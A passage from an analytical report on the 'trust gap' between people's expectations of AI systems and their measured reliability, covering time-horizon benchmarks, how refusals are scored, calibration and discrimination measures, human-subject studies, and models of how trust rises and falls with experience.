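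Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability scores are useful because two models with equal accuracy can still be very different to work with, as agents A and B are. One could object that developers should just make models more capable, since a system that is right every time is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim total confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that premise but reply that current models are far from perfect, and they expect this to last because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

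The last step is weaker than the rest. Looking up a shop's opening hours doesn't get harder when benchmarks do, and once a system gets that right 99.99% of the time, few people will care about the pattern of its errors. For autonomous work where mistakes do serious harm, Rabanser and colleagues think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They admit that a straight line through their data would take agents to 100% reliability in about three years, but they doubt the trend will hold because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a guess, though a familiar one to engineers in other fields. The objection could therefore be right for simple tasks long before it is right for running a power station.

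### How long a task can be

Success rates also depend on how hard the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty by the time a skilled human needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an agent on each task about six times and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the agent itself usually takes much less.

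Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-workers (2025) introduced the measure and found a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to Faisal's summary of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

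The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, the model's 50% horizon was about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon was about one hour. METR corrected an error in its method the following month, so the exact figures may have changed. Even so, anyone who hears that an AI system "can do a 14-hour task" would be wrong to expect it to succeed reliably at that length. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the estimate.

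A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That puts it between agents A and B. Its pass@k on these tasks would rise towards two-thirds as k grew, and its pass^k would fall towards one-third.

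METR's trends seem to conflict with the finding that reliability lags, but both can be true. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, agents are getting more dependable at any given task about as fast as they are getting capable of longer ones. New models will succeed more and more often at the same one-hour task, because it gets easier relative to what they can do. The failures that remain can still be as erratic and hard to predict as before. METR's result is the more relevant one for the trust gap, which compares success rates, and it is also the more encouraging.

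The horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Long tasks are a particular concern because METR regards measurements above 16 hours on its older set of tasks as unreliable, and human times for the new set are mostly estimates, as Faisal reports.

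A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. They come with full instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it. In one of its newer tests, models had to design an evaluation for METR's own research, and staff judged none of the designs good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work and that none of them met its standard for employees.

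Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference between benchmark results and everyday work, using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's summary of the calculation, the time horizon at 80% success on this internal work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours. These multiples are uncertain because Naam got the benchmark estimates by converting scores from a different capability index, not from METR's own measurements, and critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible. But even if the true multiple were only five, a forecaster who used METR's horizon to measure everyday reliability would greatly overstate it.

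### Factual errors and refusals

Most chatbot users ask questions, and how a benchmark scores "I don't know" can decide which model looks best at answering them. Suppose a test has 100 questions. One model answers 50 correctly and declines the other 50. A second model answers the same 50 correctly and guesses at the rest, getting five of them right. The second model scores higher if only correct answers count, but lower if each wrong answer loses a point.

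| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of all questions | 50% | 55% |
| Correct answers out of questions attempted | 100% | 55% |
| One point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong one | 50 | 10 |

If a benchmark counts only correct answers, the model that guesses more scores higher, even though 45 of its answers are false. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, identify this right-or-wrong scoring as a root cause of overconfident errors, because it rewards guessing over admitting doubt. They add that training with the same right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration.

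The penalty for wrong answers determines when a model should answer and when it should refuse. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and a refusal scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). That threshold is 50% when the penalty is one point and 75% when it is three. There is no neutral choice of c, since a wrong film title matters less than a wrong drug dose.

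SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark of short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so readers can calculate accuracy with or without refusals. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues put frontier models' accuracy on it at around 50%. They drew that figure from earlier evaluations, and the newest models may well do better. The figure doesn't measure chatbots' accuracy on everyday questions, because SimpleQA's creators chose questions that tripped up GPT-4 and the standard test makes models answer from memory, without searching the web.

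The original SimpleQA study also found that every model it tested stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has since improved, which suggests that this overconfidence has shrunk, at least when agents rate their own finished work. But their discrimination results suggest that a model can become less confident overall without getting better at identifying which of its answers are false.

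The scoring rule used to measure a trust gap has to match the survey question. If researchers ask people how often a chatbot's answers are right, the calculation should leave out refusals, because a refusal isn't an answer. If they ask how often a chatbot gives people what they need, refusals count as failures. People who expected 80% from the cautious model above would be undertrusting it by 20 points under the first rule and overtrusting it by 30 under the second.

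### Reliability in use

None of these tests measures how often a system succeeds on the tasks people bring to it. That success rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as the model, so it can fall even as the model improves if people start bringing harder tasks.

Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff an AI assistant. At first, 90% of their requests are easy, such as looking up a tax rate, and 10% are hard, such as finding why two sets of accounts disagree. The assistant succeeds on 98% of the easy requests and 60% of the hard ones:

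(0.9 × 98%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 94.2%

A year later, a better model succeeds on 75% of the hard requests and still on 98% of the easy ones. The staff have noticed that it can handle difficult work, and hard requests now make up 40% of the total:

(0.6 × 98%) + (0.4 × 75%) = 88.8%

Overall success has fallen by 5.4 points, and the failure rate has nearly doubled, from 5.8% to 11.2%, although the new model is much better at hard tasks and no worse at anything else. With the old mix of requests, it would have succeeded 95.7% of the time, so the better model added 1.5 points and the change in what people asked for took away 6.9. To keep overall success at 94.2%, the new model would have had to get 88.5% of the hard requests right.

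The firm's partners might see the number of mistakes rising and decide that the assistant has got worse, while its developer cites a benchmark that shows it has got better. The partners would be right about the number of mistakes, and the developer would be right about performance on the benchmark's tasks. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks is useful for comparing models because the mix of tasks stays constant, but for the same reason it is a misleading guide to how many errors people will encounter.

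Reliability engineers for conventional software call this mix the operational profile, and they need one before they can state a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents don't have a settled profile, because people can ask them for almost anything and their requests keep changing. A forecaster can still estimate reliability in use for a narrower group, such as the staff of one firm, by drawing a random sample of their requests each year and having experts grade the results. Also grading the new model on last year's sample would separate changes in the model from changes in the requests.

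## Putting trust and reliability on one scale

Suppose a poll finds that 50% of people trust AI's information somewhat, and a test finds that a chatbot gets 90% of its answers right. The 50% is a share of people and the 90% is a share of answers, so the 40-point difference between them has no meaning and can't show that the public undertrusts the chatbot.

Two hypothetical towns use this chatbot. In the first, everyone expects it to be right 90% of the time, and half the residents think that is good enough to trust it. In the second, everyone expects it to be right 60% of the time, and half also think that is good enough. A pollster would find 50% trust in both towns, although the first has a trust gap of zero and the second undertrusts the chatbot by 30 points.

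Asking people whether they trust AI's accuracy still measures the share of people who trust it, not the success rate they expect. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a representative survey of 2,002 adults, in which between 63% and 70%, depending on the topic, at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from large language models (the systems behind chatbots).

### Asking for a probability

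The remedy is to ask people how likely an answer is to be right, and then to score the same answers. Both figures are then success rates:

trust gap = mean expected accuracy − measured accuracy

Researchers can ask people about a whole set of answers ("Out of 100 answers like these, how many would be right?") or about each answer separately. The first question is quick enough for an opinion poll, but it gives only the average gap. Asking about each answer takes longer but also shows whether people can tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

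Both figures must cover the same tasks, but this rule is easy to break. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a chatbot that estimates its user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation, and displays a warning when the difference exceeds a set tolerance. After fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal problems, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand. An analyst would make the same mistake by asking people how much they trust a chatbot on cooking questions and then subtracting its score on obscure trivia.

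The precision of the gap often depends more on how many AI answers researchers score than on how many people they survey. If 1,000 people give estimates with a standard deviation of 25 points, their mean is accurate to within about 1.5 points. But if researchers score only 100 answers and 80 are right, the measured accuracy could be off by 8 points either way. Scoring 1,000 answers would reduce that to about 2.5 points.

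### Three users with the same gap

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about a city's parking rules and gets eight right. Ana, Ben and Chloe each estimate how likely every answer is to be right:

| Answers | Right or wrong | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | Wrong | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| 6 to 9 | Right | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | Wrong | 65% | 80% | 20% |

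Each person's estimates average 80%, which matches the chatbot's success rate, so all three have a trust gap of zero. But suppose they look up every answer they consider less than 70% likely to be right. Ana looks up five answers and catches one of the two mistakes. Ben looks up nothing and misses both. Chloe looks up only the two wrong answers.

Calibration error and discrimination describe these differences. To find the calibration error, an analyst groups the answers by the confidence a person gave them and compares that confidence with the share that were right. The error is the average difference, ignoring its sign and giving larger groups more weight. Ana gave five answers 95% and five 65%, and 80% of each group were right:

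Ana's calibration error = (0.5 × |95 − 80|) + (0.5 × |65 − 80|) = 15 points

Chloe's is (0.8 × |95 − 100|) + (0.2 × |20 − 0|), or 8 points. Ben's is zero, because he always said 80% and 80% of the answers were right.

The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. Ana's estimate was higher for the right answer in four pairs, lower in four and the same in eight:

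Ana's discrimination score = (4 + 8 ÷ 2) ÷ 16 = 0.5

| | Trust gap | Calibration error | Discrimination | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 15 points | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 points | 0.5 | 0 of 2 |
| Chloe | 0 | 8 points | 1 | 2 of 2 |

Ben has the best calibration but catches the fewest mistakes. If everyone were like Ben, there would be no trust gap, but people would still act on every wrong answer.

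### How far people overestimated three older models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) collected estimates of this kind from 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants had multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others had short-answer trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. All three models are now badly outdated. The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

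In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, the other 179 read explanations the researchers altered to sound more or less certain. The researchers then examined what happened when the wording matched the model's own confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
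| People, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination score** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at it. In June 2024, KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that 56% of US adults were not confident they could tell true from false in chatbots' responses. The near-chance performance suggests that their doubts were justified.

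Steyvers and colleagues define the "calibration gap" as people's calibration error minus the model's. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM2 and 2 for GPT-4o. Calibration error ignores whether people expected too much or too little, so this gap is not the trust gap, but the published figures do set limits on the trust gap. For GPT-3.5, a separate measure of overconfidence shows that at least 22 of the 26.4 points of people's calibration error came from expecting too much, so at most 4.4 came from expecting too little. The trust gap is the first amount minus the second, which puts it between about +18 and +26 points. The same calculation gives +17 to +29 for PaLM2 and 0 to +17 for GPT-4o. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people overestimated all three models, but the overtrust may have been very small for GPT-4o.

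The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose them to cover the full range of each model's confidence and so included far more low-confidence answers than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who expected 75% on both sets would overtrust the model by 12 points on the chosen questions and undertrust it by 10 on the full set. The experiments therefore can't show how much people overtrusted these models in everyday use.

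Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Each participant in the second experiment saw explanations of three lengths, on different questions. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest were a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Across the three models, the average discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy.

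Matching phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure" to the model's confidence helped because people responded sensibly to them. However, no participant received a full set of matched explanations. The researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, then kept only the estimates where the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 20.3 points and their discrimination score was 0.65, still better than with default explanations.

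Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers better but did not make their own more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone only if they can look up the correct one, ask an expert or put off the decision.

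### Experiments with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with the leading models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

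Participants judged answers right or wrong instead of giving a probability, so the share they accepted has to stand in for expected accuracy. This can exaggerate the gap, because someone who thinks every answer is 60% likely to be right could reasonably accept them all. By this measure, people who saw only the answer accepted 57.3%, an overtrust of about 7 points. People who also saw arguments for and against it accepted the same share. Yet the first group judged 53.8% of answers correctly and the second 60.4%, so the groups may again have differed in how well they told right answers from wrong ones, despite having the same average gap. With only 25 people in each group, a difference of this size could be chance.

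A third group saw the model's full reasoning and accepted 64.5% of answers, doubling overtrust to about 14 points. They accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation (76% vs. 61%), but rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (about 45% vs. 47%). Seeing the reasoning seems to have made people more likely to accept answers without helping them find mistakes, much as longer explanations did for Steyvers's participants.

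*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance instead of expected accuracy, but its results also suggest that people have trouble telling a reliable assistant from an unreliable one. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that researchers had instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. Participants who never learned which answers were correct were persuaded 48% of the time by an assistant that had always been wrong and 38% of the time by one that had always been right.

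### Estimates from the general public

All these experiments used volunteers from online panels or university students. Measuring a national trust gap would require a representative sample, and no large national survey appears to have collected percentage estimates that researchers could compare with scored answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. In May 2025 they asked a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US how often generative AI makes mistakes, and 70% said at least sometimes. But "sometimes" could mean one answer in fifty or one in three, so the result is compatible with either overtrust or undertrust.

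In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, a representative UK sample gave numerical estimates of the quality of a tool's predictions, though for only one tool. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates, which gave them a reason to think carefully without rewarding high or low trust. A national survey of chatbot users could copy this design by showing people a random sample of real questions.

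Surveys that ask for trust as a percentage could miss small changes in the gap, even with a large sample, because people may repeat a rating after their trust has shifted slightly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right and rated the AI's future accuracy from 0 to 100. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers' reanalysis of the data, found that 67.3% of the ratings were identical to the one before. Some people may not have changed their minds, but others may have rounded to a familiar number or left the slider where it was.

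### Substitutes for paired data

For past years, forecasters usually have a series of trust polls and a separate series of test scores, but no public estimates of how accurate AI is on the tested tasks. They can still compare the two series in weaker ways.

One way to compare trust and reliability is to set both series to 100 at a base date and track their percentage changes. This shows which has grown faster, but not how large the gap is or even which is higher. Suppose expected accuracy rises from 60% to 66% while measured accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. Both indices reach 110, although undertrust has grown from 20 points to 22. The choice of base date can also reverse the result. For example, Morning Consult's average net trust in AI brands in April 2026 was up about 40% from January 2025 but down about 30% from October 2025.

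Another option is to rank tasks by how much people trust AI with them, rank them again by measured accuracy, and compare the two orders. This roughly shows whether people trust AI more where it is more reliable. For example, 36% of Americans in KFF's 2024 survey trusted chatbots' responses on health and 24% on politics, and researchers could test whether chatbots were more accurate on health. But the comparison doesn't show how far trust is from reliability, because people could rank every task correctly and still overestimate AI's accuracy by 30 percentage points on each.

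A ranking also needs many tasks, because two random orders of three tasks will match one time in six, while two random orders of five will match one time in 120. The differences between tasks must be larger than the sampling error, which is doubtful for the UK survey because the trust levels for its five topics were all within seven points of each other.

Several studies suggest that people's rankings will be poor. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Biswas and colleagues found that expectations carried over between tasks. People who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 or 4 points higher at the start of the next, although their opinion was unrelated to its accuracy on the two tasks. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*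 (2025) cites experiments in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another, and did well for humans but badly for language models. It also cites experiments in which people assumed that questions that are hard for humans are also hard for AI.

The simplest substitute is to compare only the directions of change. If trust falls while accuracy rises, the gap between them, expected accuracy minus measured accuracy, has probably fallen, as long as answers to the trust question move with expected accuracy. Whether the gap has narrowed depends on where it started, because a fall from +20 to +10 narrows it but a fall from −10 to −20 widens it. In the Melbourne survey, willingness to rely on AI output fell between 2022 and 2024, and AI models improved over the same period. If people overtrusted AI in 2022, the gap probably narrowed, unless it passed zero and became undertrust.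 If they already undertrusted it, the gap widened.

When trust and accuracy both rise, that alone isn't enough to tell whether the gap between them grew or shrank, because either could have risen more. In Gallup's surveys, public ratings of how well AI performs compared with people improved between 2023 and 2026, but AI also improved over that period. To find out whether public opinion moved too little or too much, Gallup would have needed to ask people in both years how often they expected AI to succeed at particular tasks, then compare their answers with test results on the same tasks.

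## How trust responds to experience, failures and news

Forecasting the trust gap requires knowing what makes people expect more or less of a system. In laboratory studies going back more than thirty years, trust has risen and fallen with the system's own record. Outside the laboratory, people miss many of a system's mistakes and may abandon it after a bad one. They also hear about AI from journalists and politicians.

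### Trust from one trial to the next

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled by hand or left on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that the volunteers completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

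Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the last one, the plant's output and whether a pump has failed. A stripped-down version looks like this:

trust now = a × (trust last time) + b × (output) − c × (fault)

If a is 0.8, then 80% of the damage from a fault remains one trial later, 64% after two trials and about a third after five. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of faults did spread over several trials. Trust alone wasn't enough to predict who would use the automatic controls. Operators also considered how well they could do the job themselves, and a model that included trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use.

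Later models treat trust as a running tally. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent it with a Beta distribution, a curve that runs from no trust to complete trust and is highest over the most likely levels. Two numbers set its shape, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and the predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

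A success adds a fixed amount to α, and a failure adds a fixed, usually larger amount to β. Suppose a success adds 1, a failure adds 3, and a new user starts with α = 8 and β = 2, which gives 80% trust. If the next answer is right, α becomes 9 and trust rises to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. If it is wrong, β becomes 5 and trust falls to 8 ÷ 13, or 62%. Someone with a longer history, say α = 80 and β = 20, also has 80% trust, but the same wrong answer would lower it only to 78%.

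Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had worked with simulated drones for 100 trials. They gave the model each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that. Its predictions of the remaining ratings were typically off by 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. Most people's trust settled as the model predicts, but some people's fluctuated unpredictably, and four participants hardly trusted the drones at any point.

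### Where trust settles

The tally model can also predict where trust ends up after long use. Let r be the system's reliability, d the error detection rate (the share of mistakes that users notice) and w the weight of a noticed failure relative to a success. Over n tasks, the successes add rn to α. There are (1 − r)n failures, of which users notice a share d, so β grows by (1 − r)ndw. After enough tasks the starting values stop mattering and n cancels out:

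long-run trust = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)dw)

Guo and Yang derive the same formula without d, because their model assumes that people learn the result of every task.

Trust matches reliability only when dw = 1, where d is the share of failures people notice and w is the weight they give each noticed failure relative to a success. This happens, for instance, when people notice half of all failures and count each one twice. If a system is right 95% of the time and users notice every failure and give it five times the weight of a success, dw is 5 and trust settles at 79%, which is 16 points of undertrust. If they notice half the failures and give them no extra weight, dw is 0.5 and trust settles at 97%. Overtrust in this system cannot exceed 5 points, because trust cannot exceed 100%, but undertrust can be much larger.

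The formula ignores mistakes that nobody notices, but a user who misses a mistake will probably count it as a success. This makes almost no difference at 95% reliability, but it matters more for poor systems. If a system is right 60% of the time, and people notice half its failures and count those double, trust settles at 67% instead of 60%.

### When the remaining errors are harder to notice

Developers and users tend to catch obvious mistakes first, so the ones that remain in a better system may well be subtler. The formula shows what could follow. In these examples, people always count a noticed failure twice:

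| Reliability | Errors noticed | Long-run trust | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| 95% | 10% | 99% | +4 points |
| 85% | 20% | 93% | +8 points |

A developer who moves from the first row to the third halves the number of errors but creates overtrust. Moving from the first row to the fourth is worse, because the system becomes less reliable and people trust it more. This looks like progress to users, because they notice three mistakes per hundred answers instead of five.

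Some evidence suggests that people notice fewer errors when the work is hard. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. By the last survey, 96% used AI daily. On the hardest of four maths problems, 48% of answers were right, but the share of people who believed theirs was right was about 35 points higher. With only 21 to 36 people in each survey and no comparison group, the study can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

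The detection rate may also depend on trust itself. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning with planted errors, and those who reported more trust in the model spotted fewer errors. They may have trusted the model more because they missed errors, but Lee found that operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, which suggests that trust also reduces checking.

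If people notice fewer errors as their trust grows, trust may not correct itself. In a crude model, the share of errors people notice is 100% minus their trust, so someone with 80% trust catches a fifth of them. If the system is right 95% of the time, trust keeps rising towards 100% unless people give a noticed failure more than 19 times the weight of a success. Real users surely don't stop looking so completely, but a milder version of this loop would still increase overtrust even if the system didn't change.

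### Do failures count for more than successes?

The belief that trust is slow to win and quick to lose owes much to the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked college students how various hypothetical news stories about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. They said the bad news would change their trust much more than the good news would.

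Yang and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in people's own experience. In their study, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants learned after each of 40 trials whether their final answer was correct, so they could work out whether the aid had been right. On average, good advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points and bad advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

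A person with no bias can lose about three times as much trust after a failure as they gain after a success. In the tally model, this happens to someone at 75% trust who weights successes and failures equally, because their trust has 75 points of room to fall and only 25 to rise. Falls about three times as large as rises are therefore not strong evidence of a bias.

Trust after the last trial is a better test. It averaged 57% for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74% for the 80% aid and 82% for the 90% aid. Putting those figures into the formula gives a dw between 1.4 and 2. Participants could identify every failure, so d was about 1 and they gave failures up to twice the weight of successes. The estimate is rough because trust may still have been changing after 40 trials and the scale measured trust, not an expected success rate. But dw was well below the 5 that would leave people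 16 points too sceptical of a system that is right 95% of the time.

How much an experience changes trust also depends on its consequences. Among participants who had been right at first, bad advice lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it. Good advice raised trust more when it corrected a participant's mistake than when it confirmed what they already thought. A chatbot's error about a film is therefore likely to reduce trust less than an error that makes someone miss a flight, even if the chatbot's overall error rate is the same.

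The asymmetry can reverse. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people used an AI that expressed too much confidence and others one that expressed too little. Trust in the overconfident AI responded more to wrong answers than to right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29), while trust in the underconfident AI responded far more to right answers than to wrong ones (0.51 and 0.14). People seem to learn most from results that contradict what the system led them to expect, so forecasters shouldn't assume the same value of w for every system.

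### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond to seeing a machine make mistakes. Participants could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes this aversion as well documented.

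In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to have found the opposite. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the tally model, people can start with a high ratio of α to β for machines and still give a machine's failures a large w. The effect of the starting ratio fades with use but the effect of the large w doesn't, so we would expect new users to trust machines too much and some experienced users to trust them too little.

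Aversion also breaks the long-run formula's assumption that people keep using the system. The new user in the earlier example, whose trust fell from 80% to 62% after one bad answer, might stop using the system and never see the successes that could change her mind. If the system improved over the next two years, her undertrust would grow without another bad experience.

### When the system changes

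The formula also assumes constant reliability, which poorly describes AI products that are updated every few months. Someone who has used a system 1,000 times at 95% reliability, noticing every failure and weighting it equally, has an α of about 950 and a β of about 50. If an update cuts reliability to 80%, their trust is still 94% after another 100 uses. The same slow adjustment produces undertrust when systems improve. A person with 1,000 experiences of a chatbot that was right 60% of the time would trust its 95%-reliable successor only 63% after 100 uses.

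*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants followed a chatbot's instructions for setting up computer security, and some got deliberately bad advice. Their trust instead rose and fell with the latest output and showed no clear relation to the order of the tasks, as if they had set aside the chatbot's earlier performance. A realistic model of trust would give experiences less weight as they age, and the rate of that decline would determine how long trust lags behind a new release.

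### Following AI users over time

Studies of real users show no single pattern in how trust changes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering chatbots' false statements had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. Participants may have misremembered their past trust, and some apparently first learned about chatbots' false statements from an example in the survey.

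*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used the coding assistant Copilot in a short session and then on a longer project. Of the students whose trust rose after the first session, 49% trusted Copilot even more after the project, while 40% trusted it less.

Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese university students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Their average trust in AI language models, on a seven-point scale, was 4.38, 3.96, 3.92 and then 4.49. The dip and recovery would be consistent with students discovering the models' faults and then either learning to work around them or getting better models. But it would be unwise to base a forecast on these results, because the reported data include every student in all four surveys, which hardly ever happens over 18 months, and the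 sample was 81% female with almost no science students.

A US study should eventually provide more evidence on whether losses of trust have larger effects than gains, which it was partly designed to test. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes the study's panel, who answered questions about their favourite AI six times from late 2024 to mid-2025. WRKdefined's *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI* summarises what seems to be the same panel and reports that people became less willing to hand tasks to AI, especially personal ones, while their willingness to delegate professional writing held fairly steady. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434, so the true decline could be larger if people who had lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out.

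Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) classified 197,618 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025 for *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes the result as a persistent tension between trust and distrust.

### Why people who use AI more trust it more

If experience builds trust, average trust should rise as more people take up AI. NORC's November 2025 survey seems to support this, because trust in AI's information was four times as common among daily users as among people who had never used AI. In April, NORC also measured how often people used AI in their personal lives, but it didn't ask about trust.

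| Personal use of AI | Trust AI's information, November | Share of adults, April | Share of adults, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 14% | 21% |
| Weekly | 73% | 12% | 16% |
| Occasional | 56% | 23% | 26% |
| Never | 20% | 51% | 38% |

Suppose that each group had the same level of trust in April as in November. Average trust in April would then have been

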